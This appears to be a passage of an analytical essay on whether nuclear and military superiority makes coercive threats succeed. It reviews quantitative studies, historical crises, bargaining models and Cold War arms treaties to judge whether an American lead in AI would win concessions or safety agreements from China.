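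The book also contains 19 case studies, nine of failed nuclear coercion and ten of cases widely regarded as successes. The failures include the Soviet ultimatums over Berlin and the American attempt in 1968 to make North Korea release a captured spy ship, the USS *Pueblo*. Perkovich reports the book's conclusion that none of the ten was an unequivocal success, and that there is little evidence of nuclear blackmail working since the Soviet Union collapsed. According to the book, a nuclear threat might work if the challenger has weak conventional forces, if its survival is at stake, or if other countries have stopped punishing such threats.

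### The case for nuclear superiority

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), he treats a crisis between nuclear states as a contest over which side will risk more. He argues that the side with more weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one and should win more often. The same journal issue included *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), an earlier version of the rival findings.

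Kroenig examined 20 crises between nuclear states. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), an online exchange with his critics, he reports that states with the larger arsenal achieved their basic goals 53% of the time and states with the smaller one 15% of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann had objected that the superior side won only 10 of the 20 crises, no better than a coin toss. Kroenig's argument is stronger here because many crises end with neither side getting what it wanted. The superior side's record should therefore be compared with the inferior side's, which was much worse.

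Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, raise a more serious objection about sample size. Kroenig's analysis turned the 20 crises into 52 observations by counting every state separately against each of its opponents, so the 1962 Cuban missile crisis counts as both an American victory and a Soviet defeat. Kroenig answers that this is normal practice and that the pattern is visible without it, since a superior state achieved its goals in 55% of the crises and an inferior one in 20%.

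Those percentages represent 11 crises and 4 crises. If no crisis belongs to both groups, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. This is some evidence for Kroenig's view, but far from proof, and it depends on how one counts the cases. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union did well against the United States, which had far more weapons. But Kroenig also pairs the Soviet Union with Britain and France, which had smaller arsenals, and these pairs count in favour of superiority. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that the advantage disappeared when they counted allies' weapons together. Kroenig replies that allies do not always act together, as when the United States pressed Britain and France to leave Suez in 1956, and that his result holds when he drops every state with a nuclear protector.

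The finding has not held up well to reanalysis. *Survivability Not Superiority* (Higgins et al.) reworked Kroenig's data and called the result "extremely unrobust", because other reasonable ways of coding and modelling the crises remove it. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the model. In the raw figures, superior states succeeded about three and a half times as often as inferior ones. Kroenig's later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, uses the same 52 observations and puts the figure at over ten times.

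Kroenig (2013) objects that almost nothing in the list of threats predicts success, and that where a pattern does appear, it favours the weaker state, which he finds absurd. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that shows of force do predict success, and that researchers should not reject data because they dislike the results. Their reply answers the charge of bad data collection better than it explains why weaker states would have the advantage.

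Both sides could be partly right. Charles Glaser's review of Kroenig's later book (in Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*) agrees that nuclear superiority helps against a country with a handful of warheads. He thinks it stops helping once each side can destroy the other's society, because a larger attack could hardly make things worse. By that reasoning, an AI lead would give the United States more bargaining power over North Korea than over Russia. Its effect on China would depend on whether AI could remove most of China's ability to retaliate.

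### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy set up a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union dismantle and remove the missiles. American strategic forces went to their second-highest alert level. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, delivered the most explicit threat of force to the Soviet ambassador. Within two weeks of the discovery, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. The president publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

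Scholars disagree about who was threatening whom in the Cuban missile crisis, which most people regard as the best example of a successful nuclear threat. Sechser counts the United States as the challenger, because the Soviet Union tried to install its missiles quietly and never issued a threat, and he records a success. Beardsley points out that someone who starts the story before the missiles arrived could call the Soviet Union the challenger, and could say it succeeded in getting US missiles out of Turkey and protecting its Cuban ally. Kroenig asks whether the American threat was compellence or deterrence, since the change it opposed was still under way.

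If the Cuban missile crisis were no longer coded as a success, the success rate of nuclear states would fall only slightly, from 10 in 51 to 9 in 51. The coding matters much more for judging whether nuclear weapons caused the outcome. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but it also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba and could have bombed the missile sites or invaded. Ruiz and Preble (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* that Kennedy came away from the crisis unimpressed by nuclear superiority.

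Kennedy's demand was also unusually modest. He wanted the Soviet Union to undo something it had done a few weeks earlier. Dan Reiter, another reviewer in the 2020 roundtable, thinks threats work best when they demand a return to how things were. Demanding that a country close laboratories it has spent a decade building would be a much larger demand.

### Threats that really were nuclear

Most threats by nuclear states did not involve nuclear weapons. President Clinton, for example, did not hint at nuclear war when he demanded the return of Haiti's elected president in 1994. In his introduction to the roundtable, Robert Trager compares this to drivers obeying the hand signals of a traffic officer who carries a gun, when the gun probably has little to do with why they obey. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that they were testing the theory that merely having nuclear weapons gives a state an advantage,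 so every threat by a nuclear state belongs in the sample.

In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) narrowed the question to threats that invoked nuclear weapons. Only 6 of the 50 threats they count in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data were nuclear threats. Their own search of the period since 1945, which also covers wars, found ten.

| Year | Challenger and target | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
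| 1945 | United States, Japan | Surrender | Success |
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain and France | Leave the Suez Canal area | Failure |
| 1958 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1961 | Soviet Union, Western powers | Leave West Berlin | Failure |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Success, with gains for both sides |
| June 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Failure |
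| August 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Return to border talks | Success |
| October 1969 | United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Failure |
| 1973 | United States, Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | Failure |
| 2001–2002 | India, Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorists | Failure |

Three successes in ten is 30%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%. On this evidence alone, nobody can say whether nuclear threats rarely work or usually do. The results also depend a good deal on how researchers code individual cases. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the Soviet threats over Suez as two of their ten successes, while Downes and Glaser code them as a failure, because Britain and France very probably left for other reasons. Without Suez, the stricter success rate for nuclear states would be 8 in 51.

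Several of the threats were badly made. In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for a settlement. He wanted to keep the alert secret from the American public, so it was too limited to be convincing. Nobody clearly told Soviet officials what he wanted, which made it hard for them to comply.

Downes and Glaser think that the outcome depends on whether the target expected the threat. A government that stays in a dispute despite expecting a nuclear threat has already taken the rival's arsenal into account and is probably very determined, so the relative size of the arsenals is a poor guide to who will win. A target that did not expect a nuclear threat has to reconsider its position, and a large nuclear imbalance can then be decisive, as it may have been for Japan in August 1945.

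This distinction helps advocates of racing in one respect. A rival would already have taken into account an AI lead that had been visible for years, but a secret breakthrough, suddenly demonstrated, might frighten it into giving way. Japan is a poor model for such a case, though, because the United States had already destroyed Hiroshima and Japan was close to defeat. The government making the demonstration would also need to show what its AI could do without helping the target prepare.

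### What a list of threats leaves out

Selection effects could explain the poor record of nuclear states, since a target that gives way early never appears on a list of threats.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested in several ways whether nuclear states make open threats only in the hardest disputes. If so, nuclear states' demands should more often concern territory or a change of leaders, which governments resist most, but 51% of them did, against 72% for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no consistent advantage for nuclear states when they analyzed high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately. A model that estimates both the chance of a threat and the chance of its success gave the same result. They also studied disputes during which one side acquired nuclear weapons, where any concession would have been visible because the dispute already was.

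Downes and Glaser doubt that there are many hidden successes, in which a target concedes before it is threatened. A target would want to wait for the threat, which might never come, and a concession so large that only fear of nuclear weapons could explain it would be easy to notice. The nearest candidate they discuss is the American decision to recognise communist China after it built a bomb, but that decision has other explanations, including the American wish to isolate the Soviet Union. Their argument is stronger for large concessions, such as handing over a province, than for small ones, such as dropping a trade policy before announcing it.

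Beardsley also argues that more powerful states may demand more, so they could gain more even with the same success rate. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that nuclear states do not generally make larger demands. Their evidence is mostly about the type of demand, though, and a category such as territory covers both a border post and a province, so it only partly answers the objection.

The other problem is that states choose whether to build nuclear weapons. If countries that had trouble getting their way were more likely to build them, nuclear states would look bad at coercion for reasons unrelated to the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann answer that China and North Korea seem to have wanted a bomb because they feared nuclear blackmail, not because they planned to blackmail others. They note that China did not start a campaign of coercion after its first test in 1964. They agree that the question needs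 more research.

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises between nuclear states work in different ways, so a study's result depends on which crises it includes. This could explain why some studies of nuclear weapons have found no effect, some a limited effect and others a substantial one. If that is right, an average across crises is of little use for predicting a particular confrontation over AI.

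### Russia's threats over Ukraine

The lists stop in 2001 or soon after, so later events can test the conclusions people drew from them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned outsiders that interfering would bring consequences they had never experienced, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In September he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, demanded that Ukraine stop fighting, and said he was not bluffing about using every available weapon to defend Russian territory.

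Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, ignored the demand. Its army retook the town of Lyman one day after the annexation ceremony and the city of Kherson six weeks later, both in regions that Russia had just claimed. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Western governments later supplied tanks, long-range missiles and fighter aircraft, and in 2024 they allowed Ukraine to fire some of their missiles into Russia.

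Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine withdraw, but they probably deterred its supporters from doing more. NATO refused to send troops or close Ukraine's airspace, and American officials openly gave the danger of war with a nuclear power as a reason. Western governments also took months or years to approve some weapons, partly out of fear of escalation. This fits the pattern Sechser and Fuhrmann describe, in which nuclear threats are more effective at deterring than at compelling. But it is one case, and Ukraine was fighting for its survival, which makes any target harder to coerce. Downes and Glaser still judge the danger of nuclear compellence in Ukraine and over Taiwan to be significant.

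### American demands on weak states

A country with advanced AI would presumably have better conventional forces too, and the nuclear studies leave open whether general military superiority makes threats more effective than nuclear weapons do. Haun (2015), in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, examined 30 crises between 1918 and 2003 in which the United States faced a much weaker state. American leaders chose coercion in 23 of them and failed about half the time. According to *Introduction for Coercion, Survival, and War*, about half of those failures were resolved only by war.

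The success rate of around 50% is higher than the 20% for nuclear states, but the two figures are not quite comparable because Haun's definition of coercion includes limited force as well as threats. The 50% figure also comes from 23 cases, so its interval is wide, from roughly a third to 70%.

Haun argues that coercion failed mostly when the United States demanded something that threatened the target's survival, because governments in that position resisted for as long as they had the means. When Saddam Hussein faced a ground war in 1991, he chose a slim chance of victory over a concession that he thought would end his regime. This suggests that American superiority can win moderate concessions from weak states about half the time, but that large demands will often lead to war. China is not a weak state, and if Beijing came to see advanced AI as essential to its survival, a demand to give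 it up would be the kind that failed most often.

### Threats in cyberspace

Hacking is one of the first military uses of an AI lead. It avoids some of the problems of nuclear threats because a cyberattack can do limited, reversible damage, but so far it has won few concessions. The cyber researchers Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness examined 192 cyber exchanges between rival states and found that 11 of them (5.7%) produced an observable concession, according to *Cyber Strategy*, Comment Central's review of their book. In *Cyber Strategy*, a talk about the research, Valeriano (2018) says that disruption, espionage and operations that damage systems all usually fail to win political concessions.

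The reviewer calls the 5.7% figure misleading, and it should be read with care because much hacking is espionage. A spy who steals documents unnoticed has succeeded without extracting a concession. If only half of the 192 exchanges were meant to change the other side's behaviour, the success rate would be about 11%, which is still low. Even the few concessions may not be due to hacking, because states often use it alongside military threats and sanctions, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* notes.

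To make a cyber threat believable, the attacker has to show what it can do, and the target can then look for the flaw and repair it. AI would not necessarily solve this problem, but a system that kept finding new flaws faster than the target could fix them would reduce it, because the attacker would lose little by revealing one. No state had such a system during the years these studies cover, so their results are better evidence about human hackers than about what a large AI lead could do.

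## Why strength can make a threat less effective

Weaker states have defied most recorded threats from stronger ones, even though a strong state can easily carry out its threats. Political scientists explain this by looking at the choice a threat gives its target. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, builds on Thomas Schelling's observation that "One more step and I shoot" can stop people only if they also believe "And if you stop I won't."

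Let G be what the target loses by complying and H the harm from punishment. Let d be the chance of punishment if the target defies and e the chance of punishment even if it complies. Complying costs G + eH and defying costs dH, so complying is better only if

(d − e) × H > G.

Suppose G is 40 and H is 100. If punishment is 70% likely after defiance and 10% likely after compliance, the left side is 60 and the target gives in. If the challenger becomes stronger and the chances rise to 90% after defiance and 60% after compliance, the left side is 30 and the target resists, even though the threat is more believable. But a stronger challenger can also do more damage. If H rose to 150 as well, the left side would be 45 and the target would give in. Extra strength can therefore help or hurt, and Cebul and colleagues also leave open which it does.

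### A strong state can come back for more

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models one way that strength can make a threat less effective. A challenger demands a share of a good worth 1 that the target holds, and the target either hands over the share or fights. In a war, the challenger wins the whole good with probability p, and both sides suffer damage whatever the result. If the damage to the target is c, fighting leaves it with 1 − p − c on average, so it accepts any demand up to p + c. A challenger that knows c demands exactly p + c and always succeeds, so a stronger challenger demands more but succeeds no more often.

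In this model, threats fail because the challenger does not know c. The target may be weak, with a high cost of war, or tough, with a low one. The challenger can make a safe demand that either type would accept or a larger one that only a weak target would accept. If k is the challenger's own cost of war, it makes the larger demand whenever the chance that the target is tough is below

(c(weak) − c(tough)) / (c(weak) + k).

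The numbers in the table are invented. They follow Sechser's assumptions that a stronger challenger suffers less in a war and that the costs of both types of target rise in proportion.

| | Weaker challenger | Stronger challenger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war (p) | 50% | 60% |
| Challenger's cost of war (k) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cost to a tough target | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Cost to a weak target | 0.20 | 0.30 |
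| Safe demand | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Larger demand | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Makes the larger demand if the chance of a tough target is below | 25% | 37.5% |
| Average chance that the threat fails | 3% | 7% |

The last row assumes that every chance of facing a tough target, from 0 to 100%, is equally likely. The stronger challenger's threats fail more than twice as often because it takes more risks. It would lose less in a war, and it has more to gain if the target turns out to be weak. It is still better off than the weaker challenger, so its higher failure rate does not show that strength is a disadvantage.

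Sechser then lets the challenger return with a second demand. A weak target that gives in the first time reveals that it is weak and faces the larger demand next time. If it fights, the challenger assumes it is tough and asks for less. A weak target that gives in therefore loses its reputation, and this loss equals δ × (c(weak) − c(tough)), where δ is the value today of the possible second dispute. With the stronger challenger and a δ of 0.5, the loss is 0.075, so the largest demand a weak target will accept falls from 0.90 to 0.825.

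A challenger that understands this can ask for 0.825, or ask for 0.90 and give something worth 0.075 in return, and its threats will fail no more often than before. If it overlooks the cost and still asks for 0.90 without offering anything in return, even weak targets refuse. Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate this cost and to offer too little compensation.

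Sechser's example is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and he did not believe the Finns would dare to fight. His negotiators tried to find out how much Finland would concede, at one stage pointing to an island on a map and asking whether Finland would give it up. Finland refused, the Soviet Union invaded in November, and perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in just over three months of fighting. Finland ended up ceding more territory than Stalin had first demanded, so refusing looks like a mistake if he would have stopped at those demands. But Sechser (2022), in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*, notes that Stalin's invasion aimed to replace Finland's government with a puppet regime, which suggests the Finns had good reason to expect more demands.

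In *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (2018), Sechser tested the idea on more than 200 threats. Threats succeeded more often when the challenger was less able to make new demands later. The model predicts this pattern, but Cebul and colleagues point out that the data cannot show directly that fear of later demands caused it.

Other research casts doubt on the importance of reputation. Glick-Unterman (2020, *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*) searched more than 124,000 archival documents for every threat and military mobilisation that American presidents had used to compel other states since 1970. He concluded that the results call theories of reputation and assurances into question. *Dovish Reputation Theory* argues that fighting can leave a country weary of war and less willing to fight again, so a weak target that fought to protect its reputation might lose its reputation too.

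### Testing whether power undermines promises

Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which a target may refuse because it expects intolerable demands whether or not it complies, rather than because it wants to look tough. In their theory, a coercer's power makes its threats more believable but its promises of restraint less believable, while a record of keeping past bargains makes its promises more believable without weakening its threats.

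The researchers tested this in March 2018 with a nationally representative survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promised peaceful relations if the United States agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then advised the government and judged how likely China was to put pressure on American forces, both if the United States refused and if it agreed.

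| Average change in | When China was stronger | When China had kept its earlier bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (5-point scale) | +0.40 | About 0 |
| Belief in China's promise (5-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (4-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Power weakened the promise, as the theory predicts, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, so a stronger China met less resistance overall. This result supports the conventional view that strength helps a challenger. Cebul and colleagues reply that respondents were initially unsure whether China would carry out its threat, so power could make it more believable. They suggest that if a target is already sure the threat will be carried out, more power might mainly weaken the promise. That is plausible for the United States, but the experiment did not test it.

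The experiment gives better evidence for the value of restraint. Seeing a single bargain kept made respondents about 13% less willing to resist, and it did not weaken the threat. However, the respondents were members of the public imagining a crisis, and citizens of a superpower may feel less exposed to a second demand than the leaders of a small country would.

### South Africa and Libya

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, studies real governments and argues that the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise not to punish a target that complies less believable. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. A target may fear punishment after complying because the challenger has other demands, because another state might punish it anyway, or because its concession would reveal something that invites new threats. The challenger can respond by tying each punishment to one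 demand, showing that it controls anyone who might spoil the deal, and telling the target what the challenger already knows. American governments seem to give the problem little thought. Pauly finds that National Security Strategy documents since 1987 contain, on average, about 13 times as many threats as assurances.

In the 1970s and 1980s, foreign governments pressed South Africa to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while also demanding an end to apartheid, its system of white minority rule. Pauly argues from the regime's own documents that its leaders expected no relief from sanctions if they conceded only on nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues in the mid-1980s, until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid. South Africa built a small, secret nuclear arsenal despite the pressure.

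Other accounts emphasise the regime's fear of the Soviet Union and the mildness of Western pressure on an anticommunist government, and the two explanations can both be true. Believable promises can also have drawbacks, since relief from sanctions would have rewarded a government that still practised apartheid. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, but Pauly attributes this to the regime's unwillingness to leave them to a Black-majority government, so the case can show only why pressure failed.

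Coercion worked in Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi agreed in 2003 to give up his nuclear programme after negotiations with the United States and Britain. Pauly disputes the common view that the invasion of Iraq that year persuaded him by showing what could happen to governments that defied Washington. According to Pauly, the invasion and the capture of Saddam Hussein made Gaddafi more suspicious that the Americans and the British would disarm him and attack anyway, so he asked for more assurances. The two governments kept potential spoilers out of the talks and privately showed Libya intelligence from inside the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, so that Gaddafi knew he would reveal little new by confessing.

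Eight years later, American and British air power helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. The promise had been believable enough to win a deal, but it did not last. Leaders elsewhere could see this, although Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

The evidence from Libya has gaps. Nobody knows what happened to the government's archives after the civil war, so much of the account depends on American and British participants, who may overrate their own diplomacy. The threat was also very credible in 2003, so the case cannot show that assurances would have worked without such a threat. Pauly claims only that some assurance is necessary, and accepts that a target will take a bigger risk of betrayal to escape a more severe punishment.

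### When force makes the target angry

In these accounts, a target resists because of what it expects to happen next, but it may also resist because the challenger has hurt or insulted it. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) asked an online sample of Americans about a hypothetical confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. The share willing to use force to back up American claims was 40% when the scenario included no attack and 64% when it included a Chinese attack that killed an American.

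An attack might make people want a stronger response only because it convinces them that China is more hostile than they had thought. The researchers therefore compared two other stories, one in which the planes nearly collided and one in which they collided and the American pilot died. Respondents judged China's strength and intentions similarly after either story, but those who read about the death still wanted a stronger response. Reading about a pilot who died in a storm on a routine patrol had no such effect. Respondents who read about a death caused by Chinese coercion gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot.

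In the formula at the start of this section, provocation raises G, because giving in now also means leaving an injury unanswered. These experiments are about deaths, so they are weak evidence about threats alone or cyberattacks that only damage machines. A state that used AI to disable a rival's data centres without killing anyone might provoke less anger than one that bombed them.

### What a leader in AI could promise

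A state with a decisive strategic advantage from AI could offer the loser a good deal. It could promise not to attack the loser or overthrow its government, to share the technology's benefits, and to make no further demands. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China includes several of these promises.

The loser would have good reasons to doubt such an offer. The leader could make new demands at any time, and these might matter more than the first. In Sechser's model, a weak target may reject any demand larger than the safe one once the second dispute is worth as much as the first. The concession could also make the loser more vulnerable. If closing the loser's laboratories raised the leader's chance of winning the next dispute from 60% to 80%, a tough target with a war cost of 0.15 could expect to keep 0.05 of whatever the leader demanded next, instead of 0.25.

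Timing makes this worse, because Aschenbrenner expects the deal to come once everyone can see that the United States will win, which is when an American promise would be hardest to enforce. Aschenbrenner could reply that the threat would also be most frightening then, and Pauly's work on severe punishments supports that. But the American government would also have to bind its successors, and perhaps the companies that run its AI systems, for longer than the eight years that Gaddafi's deal lasted.

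Sechser's work suggests offering side payments and making smaller demands. Side payments would reassure a rival most if the leader delivered them early and could not take them back. Access to an American model over the internet would be a poor side payment because the provider could switch it off. Chips inside the rival's own data centres would be better, but they would also help the rival catch up. A smaller demand might be a limit on certain dangerous training runs instead of the closure of every laboratory. Following Pauly, the leader could also keep that demand separate from its disputes with China over Taiwan and trade, so that Beijing would get relief for that one concession.

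Third parties could hold part of the payment or judge whether each side had complied. They would be more useful if they could penalise the leader significantly, though a dominant leader might ignore them. The leader could also accept limits that the rival can check. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* argues that conventional arms control can reassure a rival and stabilise deterrence. Similarly, the leader could refrain from building the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones it would need for a disarming strike. The rival would then keep its second-strike capability, which would protect it even if the leader broke its word.

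A record of restraint would help too, but the leader would have to build that record before needing it. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866, Otto von Bismarck took no Austrian territory, and he later used treaties to convince Germany's neighbours that it was satisfied with what it had. Cebul and colleagues credit him with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades. But he had taken Alsace and much of Lorraine from France, which remained hostile.

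All these measures require the leader to give up part of what it hoped to win. A leader that keeps its demands small and leaves its rival's deterrent intact can probably get an agreement, but it would not gain dominance.

### When force needs no compliance

An advocate of racing can answer that a decisive advantage makes promises unnecessary. A country can use brute force to take or destroy something without asking, and this can succeed where a threat has failed, as it did for the coalition in Kuwait in 1991 and for Stalin in Finland. If AI gave one country overwhelming force, the poor record of threats would matter little, because that country could carry them out.

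For overwhelming force to make threats effective, it has to be very cheap to use as well as very strong. The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that American threats fail because force has become so cheap for the United States that threatening to use it no longer proves determination. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of Chamberlain's book, Sechser replies that force is not cheap enough. Airstrikes and drones cost the United States little, but the long ground operations it would need to impose its will on a stubborn enemy still cost too much. In 2011, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Gaddafi knew how far the Americans would go.

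Using brute force against China would first require a disarming strike on its nuclear forces. The attacker would then have to find and destroy or seize the computing clusters, including hidden ones and any in other countries. Copies of model weights on ordinary drives would be harder to find. The attacker would also have to stop surviving researchers from starting again, by occupying the country or watching it closely for years. Robots might one day do much of this work, and if they did it cheaply, the advocate's answer would be much stronger.

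Force also achieves less than compliance, because it can destroy a laboratory but cannot easily make engineers run one safely or make officials report what they have hidden. An occupier that wanted their help would have to convince them that they would be safe if they gave it, which would again require a believable promise.

Between these extremes, a country could be strong enough that its promises are hard to believe, but still need them. A lead of several months over a nuclear-armed rival would probably put it in that position.

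## Whether a lead brings agreement on safety

Some advocates of racing want a large lead because they expect it to make safety talks easier. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic wrote that the prospects for engaging China on AI safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage", but it gave no historical example there. On the day the paper came out, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar claim about talks that had already begun. According to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026), he said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he doubted there would be any talks if China were leading.

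Anthropic also argues that governments in a close race become reluctant to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. That is a reason to expect a country with a comfortable lead to be more careful at home, which it could do without any agreement with China.

### What a lead does to a bargain

A country that is behind and expects to fall further behind has good reason to accept limits, which might keep the gap from growing. But a limit at current levels would also keep it behind permanently, so it will refuse if it hopes to catch up. The leader may see no reason to accept limits while it is winning.

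Suppose two countries compete for influence and the weaker one has 30% of it. Continuing the race would hurt each side as much as losing 5 percentage points of influence, counting both spending and the risk of accidents. If both expect the race to leave their shares unchanged, the weaker side will accept any deal that gives it more than 25%, and the stronger side will let it have up to 35%. If both expect the weaker side to fall to 10%, it will accept anything above 5%, and the stronger side will allow up to 15%. The larger lead gets the leader better terms, but the range of deals both sides would accept is ten points wide in both cases.

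Let x be the share the weaker side expects to end up with if the race continues, y the share the stronger side expects it to end up with, and c and d what the race costs each of them. A deal that both prefer to racing exists whenever

x − y < c + d.

If the weaker side expects to climb to 40% and the stronger side expects it to fall to 20%, their expectations differ by 20 points, and racing costs of 5 points each are too small to produce a deal. If accidents convince both sides that racing costs them 12 points each, a deal becomes possible. In this model, a lead can help produce a deal if it is so obvious that the weaker side gives up hope of catching up, but it can also hinder one by making the leader too optimistic. The model also assumes that both sides will keep the deal, which is a large assumption when the stronger side's promises are hard to believe.

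### The Cold War treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on nuclear weapons for more than 40 years, while the American lead shrank from a monopoly to nothing. The table lists six of the main proposals.

| Proposal | Balance at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy, 1946 | American monopoly | Soviet Union refused |
| Ban on nuclear tests except underground, 1963 | About 28,000 American warheads and 4,000 Soviet ones | Signed |
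| Freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, 1964 | United States had several times as many long-range missiles | Soviet Union refused |
| Freeze on missile launchers, 1972 | More Soviet launchers, more American warheads | Signed |
| Limits on missile defences, 1972 | Rough parity in offensive weapons, American lead in defensive technology | Signed |
| Ban on medium-range missiles based on land, 1987 | Rough parity overall, more Soviet missiles of this kind | Signed |

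The 1963 test ban is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim, because the United States was far ahead when both sides signed it. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had wanted a ban on all tests, but the talks stalled over inspections, which the Americans thought they needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. The Americans asked for seven a year, and Khrushchev offered three. In the summer of 1963 the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty and finished it in less than two weeks. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara defended it in the Senate partly by arguing that it would help prolong American superiority.

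Historians mostly attribute the test ban to other causes. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, people in many countries were alarmed about radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth, and both governments hoped to make it harder for China and others to build a bomb. The treaty also did little to restrict either side, since it allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out about 700 more of them.

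In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number of long-range missiles and bombers. Soviet officials turned it down because it would have locked in the American advantage and brought in inspectors. In 1972, after catching up, they accepted a five-year freeze on launchers in the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The comparison is useful because the two proposals were similar and the nuclear balance had changed. But other things had changed too. Satellites could now count missile silos, so nobody needed inspectors, and Moscow had a new leader who wanted better relations and trade with the West.

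The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, is a better case for bargaining from strength. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told Johnson that missile defence was morally better than offence and saw no reason to limit it. Two years later the Senate approved an American system called Safeguard by a single vote. Soviet negotiators then became eager to limit defences, while the Americans mainly wanted to stop the Soviet missile build-up. Each side got part of what it wanted. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, credited Safeguard. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives more credit to Soviet scientists, who learned from American colleagues why defences might speed up the arms race and then persuaded their own government. Both explanations are plausible. The Soviets would have had less reason to sign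 if they had not feared Safeguard, but the Americans gave up a system that half the Senate did not want.

The United States had begun putting several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. It had a clear lead in this technology and would not trade it away, so SALT did not limit it, and the United States passed up a chance to stop the race while it was ahead. The Soviets followed in the mid-1970s with bigger missiles that could carry more warheads, which put American silos at risk. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

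People who believe in bargaining chips most often cite the 1987 INF Treaty. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed SS-20 missiles that could hit any city in western Europe. In 1979 the NATO countries decided to deploy 572 American missiles there from 1983 while offering to negotiate. President Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up all such missiles. The Soviets refused, and they walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. Four years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted terms close to Reagan's. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

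The American missiles probably explain the terms, because without them the United States would have had no comparable missiles to trade. They explain the timing less well. Gorbachev's predecessors faced the same missiles and refused, and Gorbachev later called the SS-20 deployment an unforgivable adventure. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, in *Reagan and the Russians* (1994), argue that American pressure did not cause the change in Soviet policy and may have delayed it. They quote Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev, who said that the hard line had played no role at all. Both Yakovlev and American officials had reasons to credit their own side.

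The American missiles also worked as bargaining chips because Reagan was willing to destroy them. He refused to give up his planned space-based missile defence. At Reykjavik in 1986, he and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all their ballistic missiles, but the talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining the defence programme to the laboratory.

Six proposals are too few to estimate a success rate, and leaders, technology and public mood also changed over the period. But the pattern fits poorly with the idea that the prospects for agreement are best when the lead is largest. The two refusals came when the Americans were furthest ahead and asked the Soviets for the most. While the Americans still had a large lead, they got a test ban that let both sides go on testing. The agreements that limited the weapons themselves came when the two sides were near parity.

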